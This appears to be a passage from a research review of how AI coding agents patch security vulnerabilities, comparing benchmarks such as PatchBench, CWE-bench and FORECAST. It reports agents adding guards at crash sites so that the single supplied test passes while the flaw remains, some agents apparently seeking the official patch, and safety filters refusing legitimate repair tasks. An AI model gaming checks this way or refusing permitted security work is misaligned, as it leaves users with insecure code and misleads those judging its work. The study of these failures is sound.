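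## How often security patches stop the crash and keep the flaw

Many security bugs leave a record of where the program went wrong, so researchers can measure how far a patch is from the defect. Many of these bugs, especially in C and C++, are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Developers look for them by building the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses as the program runs and reports illegal ones. The report includes the crash stack, which lists the function that crashed, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. Researchers can compare that list with the functions the developers' fix changed.

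If the settings program had such a report, the stack would show the scheduler function and its callers but not the loader, which had already returned. An agent that edits only functions on the stack therefore couldn't repair the loader.

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 security bugs in C and C++ projects. The agent receives the code, the sanitizer's report and a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the bug, and its patch passes if the PoC no longer causes a crash. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. The developers' fix was outside the stack in only 92 tasks, so the 81% alone is weak evidence that the agent fixed symptoms. But in those 92 tasks, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and passed.

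### A compiler bug that crashed the virtual machine

One of the SEC-bench tasks is CVE-2022-1276, a bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine then runs. Both have to use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. With 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and passes the array in a single slot.

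The compiler got this wrong for some assignments that included a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, which makes 15 in total. It set the limit to 13, but a later check used 14, so the compiler didn't pack the arguments when there were exactly 13 ordinary ones. The virtual machine took the count of 15 to mean that the first slot held an array, and it treated the ordinary value there as the array's address. Reading from that address caused the crash.

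The developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which came from replacing part of a string, but the virtual machine's other routines read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an illegal read.

The patch also left in place a failure that produces no error message. If the first argument is an array, the new check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it held the whole argument list, so the program computes its answer from the wrong values. The sanitizer's report did not point the agent directly to the compiler, which had finished running before the virtual machine crashed.

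### Choosing bugs whose cause is off the stack

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from bugs of this kind. They started with ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities that come with the developers' fixes, and recorded two sets of functions for each bug. F_c contains the functions on the stack at the crash. F_p contains those on the stack when the program first reaches code that the developers' fix concerns. They kept a bug only if the functions that needed fixing were not on the crash stack and the overlap

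ρ = |F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c|

was at most 1/2. Suppose a function called main runs the loader and then the scheduler. F_p is {main, load_timeout} and F_c is {main, deadline}. They share one function out of three, so ρ = 1/3 and the bug qualifies.

Models may have seen the published fixes for public vulnerabilities in training. On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own. When the same models saw only the faulty code and couldn't explore the project or run anything, the figure was 11%. Shen and colleagues attribute the resemblance to memorisation and suggest that models recall more when they can see more of the project. Another possible reason is that agents that can test their work write more correct patches, and correct patches for a simple missing check tend to look alike.

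To make memorised fixes less useful, the researchers moved each bug into the newest version of its project where it could still be added. They then changed the surrounding code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables or moving a condition into a separate function. For each of three representative agents, at most 1.4% of the patches on the finished tasks closely resembled the reference patch.

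They also reviewed the developers' fixes by hand, because ARVO's records contain mistakes. For a bug in the graphics library Skia, the recorded fix only changed how the test program interpreted its input, so the old input no longer triggered the crash. The researchers discarded cases like this and removed unrelated changes from other fixes. That left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

### Checking more than the reported crash

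PatchBench tests each patch on many inputs besides the proof of concept (PoC) that triggered the original crash. For each task, it ran two fuzzers, which are programs that generate test inputs automatically, for ten minutes each. One followed the path of the original crash part of the way and then diverged from it, and it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug. The other explored the program more broadly and found a median of 4.

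The researchers ran the inputs on both the vulnerable program and a version with the reference patch. This separated inputs that crash only the vulnerable version from harmless inputs that crash neither. A patch counts as a solution only if:

1. no input from the crashing set still triggers a sanitizer error;
2. no harmless input triggers a new one;
3. the program's output on harmless inputs matches its output with the reference patch;
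4. every project test that passes with the reference patch still passes.

The first condition checks security, and the other three check that the patch preserves intended behaviour. For the settings bug, the third condition would catch Patch A if the harmless inputs included a case that reached the wrong deadline.

Shen and colleagues ran 11 agents on the benchmark. The table shows four of them and the average for all 11.

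| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops every related crash tested | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Checking only the original crash overstated success by a factor of 1.83, and a training reward based on that check would also overstate it. The check also distorted the ranking of models. In the open-source agent OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped the crash 18 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

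The prompt clearly instructed the agents to target the underlying root cause and make sure that the fix addressed it. But the command it gave them for checking their work ran only the original PoC, so an agent that had added a guard at the crash site would see the check succeed.

A larger budget made little difference. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain after $15. Claude Code rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. At $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of the tasks. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, so these results don't show what a higher setting would achieve. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

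### What the rejected patches did

Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and described four patterns. The most common, an incomplete guard near the crash, accounts for 41 of Codex's 81 rejected patches, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of 72 from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it. Other inputs still crashed the program by carrying the same bad values to different arrays.

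In the second pattern, the agent changes code downstream of the defect and stops all the crashes tested, but the program still behaves incorrectly. A loop in Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, skipped an invalid face without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the function now returned a different number of faces and a different mesh layout from the reference version.

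Some agents instead delete the code that crashes. This can be correct, as when a program frees the same memory twice and the patch removes the second free. But in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup removed the entire block that extracted information about encrypted connections. The fourth pattern is a check so broad that it also rejects valid input. Shen and colleagues found this less often, because agents' checks are usually too narrow.

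Their report gives full counts only for the first pattern. Partial counts for two others come from 18 Codex patches that failed only because the program's output was wrong. The researchers reviewed all 18 by hand and concluded that none fixed the vulnerability. They assigned 15 to the second pattern and 3 to the fourth, though some patches fit more than one.

Some patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place. A manual review found this in 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches (about 9 of 126) and 6.8% of those from a system called Atlantis.

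Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks. As a rough estimate, 24% of those patches left at least part of the flaw, counting the 41 incomplete guards and the 9 incomplete patches that passed. If every other rejected patch also left the flaw in place, the share would be 43%. Both figures are higher than the 2% to 18% that the audits of ordinary bugs suggest. But PatchBench deliberately selected bugs for which a guard at the crash site is likely to be wrong, so the share across all security bugs is probably lower.

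### Using the maintainers' own tests

An October 2026 study by Le and colleagues at Northwestern University covers 112 bugs from 84 projects: 62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust. They didn't select bugs by where the fix lay, and they judged patches by a different standard. A patch had to build, stop the crash in ten repeated runs, pass the project's older tests and then pass the test that came with the maintainers' fix.

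A bug in PHP shows what the last step adds. PHP's range() function builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []), which passes a decimal number and an empty array, crashed. PHP represents each type of value by a number, and range() added the endpoints' type numbers together to decide whether to treat both endpoints as text. Some mixed pairs passed this test by mistake, so the function tried to read a non-text value as text.

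The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which raises an error just before the unsafe read unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP should accept range(9.9, '0') by converting the text to a number, and the defensive patch rejects that call. The developer's test checks that the call returns the exact list expected, so only the maintainers' patch passes.

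The study also varied how much information the agent received. On the Go bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped 69.4% of the crashes when it had only the bug description and instructions for building and testing the project. When it also had the PoC, a short readable program that called the faulty function, it stopped 95.2%. The PoC helped much less with the developer's tests, where the agent's success rate rose from 41.9% to 48.4%.

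The form of the example also mattered. Providing the PoC changed neither rate for the C and C++ bugs, where it was usually a file of raw data and the agent already had a sanitizer report showing where the program crashed.

### Whether better models close the gap

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs, using the same agent software and instructions. The models did not receive the PoC.

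| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

In Le and colleagues' results, success on the developer's tests improved more than success at stopping crashes over the whole period, although they write that it improved "much more slowly". The developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 percentage points and the crash-stopping rate by 12.5, so the gap between them narrowed from 33.9 points to 29.5. The gap first widened with Sonnet 4.5 and then shrank with Opus 4.7.

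Complete repairs rose by 19 bugs, a fairly large improvement, but the number of patches that stopped the crash but failed the developer's test fell by only five. Each model ran only once, so a difference that small could be chance. The comparison also mixes newer models with bigger ones, because Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models. Some of the gain may come from memory, since all the bugs are public and newer models may have seen more of the fixes.

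PatchBench helps test that last possibility because it altered the code to make memorised fixes less useful. In OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 44% of the tasks in which it stopped the original crash, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59%. The two models stopped almost the same number of crashes, so nearly all of the improvement came from better patches. Claude models also improved, from 44% with Sonnet 4.5 to 52% with Opus 4.8.

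Better models therefore seem to narrow the gap, and faster than crash-stopping rates alone would suggest. But about a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches failed the maintainers' tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed about two fifths of the PatchBench tasks in which it had stopped the crash. These results suggest that the problem persisted in the models of mid-2026, but they don't show how much further the models released since then have narrowed the gap.

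### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The most pessimistic figures come from the security company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, recently enough that the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. The researchers also chose bugs whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths.

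They varied the instructions and the tools available, and some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 in which the agent appeared to look for the official patch. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the remaining 6,080 patches divided as follows:

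- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects.
- 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour.
- 53.9% left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when all the information about the vulnerability and the fix was correct, and fell to 15% when information about either was wrong.

The first two groups also contained weak repairs. In more than a third of these patches, the agent tried to block the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One of the vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised particular characters in the input, but an attacker may find another string that gets through. A proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

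These percentages are less precise than the large number of patches makes them look. The patches were repeated attempts at just six bugs, which the researchers chose for their difficulty, and results varied considerably between bugs. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each grading its own and the other's, and the published rates are averages of the two models' grades.

1Password sells security software, so it has an interest in the subject, and the study was its new research team's first project. The study also criticised patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to find and repair bugs in open-source projects. OpenAI's partner in that initiative is the security firm Trail of Bits, which became the study's main critic. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the initiative produced 64 pull requests across 19 projects in its first week.

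Wheeler summarises Trail of Bits' objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The firm objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used their default reasoning settings. It found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches it counted (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Wheeler and Trail of Bits both point out that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. The 86% and the 26% measure different things on different sets of patches, so the difference between them is not the rate of symptom patches.

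*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors, overlooks directly relevant earlier work, and calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". Given these faults and a sample of only six bugs, the study is useful mainly for its examples, and its headline figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for security patches in general.

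### Repair without a crash report

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), from the company Collinear AI, reports a more favourable result. It has 250 tasks in eight languages, created by planting vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but no crash report. It isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, where the flaw is or how many places are affected.

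Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts. It solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts, and 53% (132 tasks) on all four. In C and C++, the languages PatchBench covers, it succeeded in 75.0% of attempts. These scores are higher than the best on PatchBench, even though the agent had to find the flaw as well as repair it.

The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much agents improved. CWE-bench used newer models at high reasoning effort, and it didn't select flaws whose cause lay far from their effects. It also gave agents no crash report, which may have helped by leaving them no reported crash line at which to add a guard. But attempts could also fail because the agent never found the flaw or because a model's safety filter refused the task.

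A high score is informative only if the checks reject incomplete repairs. Each CWE-bench patch has to block a set of exploits and keep the project's functions working. While designing these checks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had several AI judges examine sample patches, and people reviewed the cases where the judges and the automatic checks disagreed. The researchers added tests when an incomplete repair got through, and replaced tests that required a fix to be structured in one particular way. They don't report how many incomplete repairs still pass, so there is no figure to compare with PatchBench's 7%.

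### When a suspicious patch is sound

A patch at the crash site can fix the root cause if the function that crashes is the one that should have checked its input. The crash stack also includes that function's callers, so a patch to a function on the stack can still be upstream of the failure.

The 64% figure from SEC-bench counts patches that changed at least one function on the stack, so it isn't a rate of symptom patches. Some of those patches may also have changed the right function elsewhere, and others may have fixed the bug correctly in a different place from the developers. PatchBench's behavioural tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on where the patch is.

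Failing a developer's test doesn't prove that a patch kept the flaw either. The patch may fix the flaw but break something else, or the test may require a design choice that the bug report didn't mention. *CVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities (not to be confused with CWE-bench), uses tests that fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the official fix. According to a May 2026 correction, five of these tests had rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting the tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points.

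The scoring software causes some of the recorded failures. In a case from the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the root cause and then, as instructed, extended the project's tests. The maintainers had changed the same test file, so the scoring program couldn't add their version and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found such conflicts in up to 32% of cases in a full run. Their software now restores the affected files before adding the developer's test.

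Le and colleagues also treat a pass only as evidence that a patch is close to what the maintainers intended, not as proof that it is correct. They left out bugs whose fixes came without a meaningful new test, so their sample probably favours well-maintained projects, where the intended behaviour is easier to establish.

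## Whether knowing the cause improves the repair

An agent may leave a flaw in place because it never found the cause, or because it found the cause and still wrote a poor patch. Researchers can study which by giving an agent information about a bug before it starts and comparing the results with unaided runs. Two large studies from late 2026 did this and seem to disagree. Shi and colleagues reported in October that the output of fault localizers hardly ever helped, while Smytzek and colleagues reported in November that a computed diagnosis raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

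### Locations the agents could find themselves

Shi and colleagues tested six localizers built on language models. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca start from the text of an issue, so they ran on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL start from a failing test, and they ran on Defects4J, a set of 854 Java bugs. The repair agent, mini-SWE-agent, works only through shell commands and used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as its model. For each of the 18 combinations of localizer and model, the researchers compared one run per bug with the localizer's suggestions in the prompt to one run without them.

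The suggestions changed the success rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and the change was negative in 17 of the 18 combinations. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the study doesn't show that localizers lower the success rate, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for models like these.

In 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, the agents opened a file that the reference patch changes, even without suggestions. With suggestions, they opened such a file up to two steps sooner and usually used fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on the repair. But in 13 of the 18 combinations, running the localizer took more tokens than it saved.

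Even when a localizer's first suggestion was correct, the agent's success rate changed by only −2.6 to +1.7 points. Localizers also did best on bugs that were already easier for the agent. On Defects4J, GPT-5.6 Luna working alone fixed 79% of the bugs where AutoFL's first suggestion was right and 63% of those where AutoFL found nothing correct.

Wrong suggestions could lower an agent's success rate. Where OrcaLoca found no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Agents usually opened the suggested files first, and many then found the right code. Shi and colleagues read 40 runs in which every suggestion was wrong. In 17 of them, the agent made its main edit outside the suggested code, and 13 of those patches passed. Of the 23 patches with the main edit in the suggested code, 9 passed.

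### Correct locations and written causes

A perfect localizer might still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Luna correct information about the bug. Some runs received the files, or the functions and classes, that the reference patch changes. Others received a short description of the bug's cause, with or without the locations. An agent wrote these descriptions from the issue, the old code and the reference patch, and was told to leave out where and how to make the repair.

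The researchers repeated the test on three other sets of tasks: SWE-bench Verified with direct location clues removed from the issues; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images; and 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, where repairs are larger.

| Information given | Verified | Verified, fewer clues | Multimodal | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| Correct files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
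| Correct functions and classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Cause, functions and classes | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

On the ordinary Verified issues, the cause helped slightly more than the locations, and the two together helped most. All the gains were larger when the issue contained fewer clues, with the combination adding 13.0 points instead of 6.6. This fits the results for the six localizers, because a well-written issue already contains much of what a localizer would report.

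Each task ran only once in each condition, so small differences mean little. On Verified, the results with causes and with locations differ by 8 tasks out of 500. In the earlier experiment, adding LocAgent's suggestions changed GPT-5.6 Luna's result on 39 tasks, 16 for the better and 23 for the worse. A gap of 8 could therefore easily be chance, but the 33 extra tasks that the agent solved with both kinds of information would be hard to explain by chance.

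On SWE-bench Pro, no kind of information raised the number of solved tasks by more than 8. Patches there change 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified, and a short description of the cause may not help much in coordinating changes across several files. The flaws that OpenAI found in this benchmark could also explain the result, because knowing the cause doesn't help an agent meet a requirement it wasn't given.

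Shi and colleagues also found that when a model fixed the same bug in at least two conditions, its successful patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. They changed different files in about a tenth of cases. Some reference patches (20% in Verified and 29% in Defects4J) only add lines, as Patch B does in the settings loader, so the old code contains no faulty line for a localizer to identify.

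### How FORECAST builds a cause chain

Smytzek and colleagues explain their tool, FORECAST, with a small program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. Its subtraction code adds by mistake, so 2 − 3 gives 5. Seven of the program's tests pass and two fail.

FORECAST proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records details of each run, such as which conditions were true, which functions called which, and where the program set and later used each variable.
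2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls, so that it can compare passing and failing runs at the same call.
3. At each call, it scores every recorded fact by how well it separates failing runs from passing ones.
4. If no single fact separates them perfectly, it tries pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or".
5. It drops facts with scores below 0.6 if stronger ones exist, removes duplicates, and keeps at most ten facts in the order in which they occurred.

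The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

score = (a·d − b·c) / sqrt((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of failing observations in which the fact holds and c is the number in which it doesn't, while b and d are the same counts for passing observations. A fact scores 1 if it holds in every failing observation and no passing one. If it holds in one of two failing observations and none of three passing ones, it scores 3 / sqrt(1 × 2 × 3 × 4) = 0.61.

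For the subtraction bug, FORECAST found 19 candidates and kept four. They mostly come from the failing test 2 * (1 − 1):

1. While the program reads the part in brackets, its check for a plus sign is false (0.61).
2. The function that reads sums and differences returns a value (0.61).
3. The multiplication code calls the subtraction code, which it never does in a passing run (0.66).
4. The multiplication code uses its stored left-hand number (1.00).

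FORECAST appends this list, with file names and line numbers, to the issue, and the agent then works as usual. The third item leads to the function that contains the defect. The list doesn't include the faulty line because the test 1 − 0 also runs that line and still passes, since adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it.

The fourth item has the highest score but is unrelated to the bug. It appears because the left-hand side is a plain 2 in the failing test and a sum in the passing test, (1 + 2) * 3. The program would also get (1 + 1) * (1 − 1) wrong, so the plain number isn't a cause of the failure. FORECAST joins the items with "leads to", even though it never tests whether one causes the next.

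### What the cause chain added

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, with five agents and two models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average success rate rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. With Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, it rose from 31.2% to 56.1%, which is higher than Haiku's rate without the diagnosis. All ten combinations of agent and model improved, by 8.3 to 45.0 percentage points. The improvement persisted when the researchers repeated runs.

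They then changed what the agents received, using Qwen3.5 and two of the five agents. The table shows how many of the 300 issues each agent solved. The first two rows are averages of three runs.

| Added to the issue | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| The cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| The chain of a different issue | 119 | 54 |
| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
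| Only the causes' locations | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| The cause chain and the test output | 234 | not tested |

Giving agents a causal chain from a different bug in the same project didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from a longer prompt or general information about the project. Locations alone preserved only about a tenth of the gain, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found. Shuffling the causes removed about 60% of the gain. Replacing "leads to" with "then" made no significant difference, so the agents benefited from the order of the causes rather than the causal wording.

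Only 55% of the chains named a file that the reference patch changes, but much of the benefit came from the other chains. With Haiku, success rose by 23.7 points on issues where the chain named such a file and by 20.7 points on the rest. Smytzek and colleagues conclude that a chain helps by showing which code the failing test runs and which values and branches differ in that code.

These results match what supporters of computed diagnosis would predict. The tool takes a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug, and almost 11 hours for the slowest. But with Haiku, the agents needed 60% fewer tokens per solved issue.

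The extra patches were mostly sound, but the study gives no clear evidence that a diagnosis makes symptom patches rarer. One of the researchers compared 50 passing patches from each of two setups with the developers' fixes, and judged 43 correct in one setup and 45 in the other. The rest missed part of what the developers intended. Among the sampled issues that the agents could also solve without FORECAST, 48 of 56 patches were correct with the diagnosis and 47 of 56 without it. The samples are small, and the researcher knew which condition each patch came from.

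### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree about locations but disagree about how much an explanation adds. Both used mini-SWE-agent, so their results can be roughly compared. A written cause raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, while a cause chain raised Haiku 4.5's by 11.0 points and Qwen3.5's by 25.0 on SWE-bench Lite. Stronger models have fewer failures left to fix, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. As a share of the bugs each model had failed on, the net gain was still smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 17%, than for Haiku 4.5, at 25%, or Qwen3.5, at 42%.

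One possible reason is that stronger models can work out more of the diagnosis themselves. The comparison is only suggestive, because the bugs and the form of the explanation differ too. Haiku and Qwen3.5 also ran without extended reasoning, and Smytzek and colleagues note that models which reason before answering may benefit either more or less.

The explanations also came from different sources. The six localizers worked from the same issue or failing test that the agent had, so they could only rearrange information it already had. FORECAST used the maintainers' tests, which three of the five agents never saw and which also decided whether a patch passed. The written causes in the study by Shi and colleagues came from the reference patch, so in both studies the more useful information came from people who already knew the fix.

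### Whether the diagnosis gives away the answer

A diagnosis based on the grader's tests may help by revealing the required behaviour rather than the cause. Issues often leave that behaviour unclear, and the maintainers' tests define it. Suppose the documentation of the settings program didn't define a number without a unit. "The loader returns None when the text ends in neither 's' nor 'm'" would be a diagnosis. "The loader doesn't treat a plain number as seconds" sounds like a diagnosis too, but it also shows that the agent should accept "30" and not reject it with an error message. Someone who had read Patch B would naturally write the second sentence.

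Smytzek and colleagues addressed this objection. Two of their agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, could run the grading tests in both conditions. With Haiku, RepairAgent still improved from 44.3% to 89.3% and AutoCodeRover from 59.7% to 70.0%. For mini-SWE-agent, the failing tests and their output provided only 40% of the benefit of the chain. They also inspected every chain that came close to the edited code and found none that stated the fix.

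This is good evidence that the chain adds something beyond the tests, but weaker evidence that it helps agents understand the bug, because the same tests produced the diagnosis and graded the result. A chain that shows where the grader's test takes a different path may help an agent pass that test without helping on other inputs that trigger the same defect. RepairAgent's results are especially hard to interpret because it submits only patches that have already passed the grader's tests.

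The study by Shi and colleagues has no comparable control. They told the agent that described the causes not to include locations or fixes, but did not test whether the descriptions still revealed which of several reasonable repairs the maintainers had chosen.

Some systems produce a diagnosis from the issue alone, without either source of leakage. *SHERLOC* (2026) gives the repair agent a written root cause and a location. In an example from Astropy, it correctly explained that a check for functions returned false for properties, so the program failed to copy their documentation. In another, from Django, it wrongly blamed missing code for one type of object when the fix belonged in a different file. According to Shi and colleagues, *SHERLOC* reports a higher repair rate on average, but not for every agent and model. The diagnoses an agent can realistically obtain are sometimes wrong, so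 they may help less than those written with access to the answer.

### Which information helps most

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared five kinds of information on tasks from three benchmarks. They gave each kind separately to SWE-agent and told it to trust the information fully. These are the results for bug fixes:

| Information | What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|---|
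| None | Only the issue and the code | 23.2% |
| Regression tests | Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% |
| Edit location | The code that the reference patch changes | 37.1% |
| API usage | The function calls that the reference patch adds or changes | 37.7% |
| Execution context | The calls leading to the error or to the place of the fix | 39.8% |
| Reproduction test | The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | 67.3% |

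The reproduction test was by far the most useful, but it is also the test used to grade the patch. It helped just as much with new features, raising success from 13.3% to 59.5%. A missing feature has no defect to trace, so most of this benefit probably comes from knowing what the patch must do to pass. The execution context is closer to a diagnosis and helped more with bug fixes (16.6 points) than with new features (9.3 points).

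Li and colleagues argue that the tests help by clarifying the task, not by exposing details that an agent could never infer. When they replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the benefit fell by only 4%. They checked 50 patches by hand and the rest with GPT-5, and found none that cheated. But the summary still came from the grading tests. The result shows that agents benefit from the requirements even without the exact test code, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing the requirements from the effect of knowing the cause.

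Their other experiment avoids this leak. A stronger model wrote a reproduction test from the issue, and a weaker model used it to make the repair. This raised the weaker model's success by 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the pair did better than the stronger model working alone. When the weaker model did both jobs, no kind of information added more than 4 points, so most of the benefit came from the stronger model's skill. Good reproduction tests are also hard to write, and only 20.5% of the tests that agents wrote fully reproduced the problem.

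*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) instead tests the effect of removing information from reports. Agents were significantly less likely to succeed without suggested fixes. Success fell most when suggested fixes and location clues were both removed, even though the report still described the observed and expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug. Like the experiments with fewer location clues, this suggests that locations matter most when the agent has little other information to guide it.

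### Reaching the right line and leaving it

Information about a bug helps only if the agent uses it. Before they built Kumushi, Wang and colleagues studied an older security agent called PatchAgent, which had failed to fix 24 vulnerabilities in ten attempts each. For 9 of them, it never examined the place the developers had changed. For another 9, it examined the right line but then edited something else. For the remaining 6, it edited the right line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. Better localization could have directly helped with only the first 9.

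The libsndfile bug described earlier shows how this drift happens. Codex found the cause, worked out that the program should reject any file whose block size didn't fit the number of channels, and wrote down the correct formula. It then read several related functions, dropped most of the check, and patched the symptom instead by adding guards inside the decoding loop.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary bugs. It examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved, all with short reference patches. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In 10 of the tasks, the agent treated the symptom or misjudged how much code the fix should cover. In one, the resolution of a Matplotlib chart doubled when a program saved and reloaded it on certain Macs. The agent changed the display code in four files, while the maintainers corrected the saved data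 in three lines. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Kumushi tries to prevent drift by choosing which functions the agent reads first. It makes many variants of the crashing input and records which functions they run. It then ranks the functions using these records, the crash report and an analysis of the source code, without drawing on the developers' fix. The agent starts with the 20 highest-ranked functions.

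Kumushi and Codex used the same model on 178 vulnerabilities, and their patches passed the automatic checks almost equally often, at 85.4% and 86.0%. For the 144 bugs that both tools had apparently fixed, reviewers who didn't know which tool had written each patch preferred Kumushi's for 68 and Codex's for 39, and rated the other 37 as equal. They classed 84.9% of Kumushi's passing patches as root-cause fixes, compared with 77.8% of Codex's, though this difference could be due to chance.

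Information about the cause might improve patches that would have passed anyway. Counting passing patches, as Shi and colleagues did, would miss this benefit. But Kumushi's agent also received guidelines for writing good fixes, ran in different software, and cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex. Any of these differences could explain part of the reviewers' preference.

Directing an agent's attention can also backfire. In another mruby bug, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after calculating where a jump should land. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine crashed. Kumushi's ranking didn't lead to the responsible compiler code, and its agent added a guard in the virtual machine. Codex, which had no ranking, wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed that the jump was off by one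 byte, and repaired the compiler.

### Separating a diagnosis from a leaked answer

An experiment could vary the diagnosis and the requirements independently. For each bug, the researchers would write one short text stating the requirement and another giving the diagnosis. For the scheduler crash, the requirement might be "With the setting '30', a job that starts at second 100 should have a deadline of 130." The diagnosis might be "The text '30' ends in neither 's' nor 'm', so the loader returns None, and the scheduler crashes when it adds None to a number." One group of runs would get neither text, one only the requirement, one only the diagnosis, and one both.

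The diagnosis would have to come from information available before the repair, such as a test written from the user's report. Smytzek and colleagues leave diagnoses based on such tests to future work. Other people would then write the grading tests from the project's documentation, without seeing the diagnosis. These tests should cover failures that the same defect causes but the report never mentioned, such as the crash in the retry module. Reviewers who didn't know which group a patch came from would also judge whether it corrected the defect.

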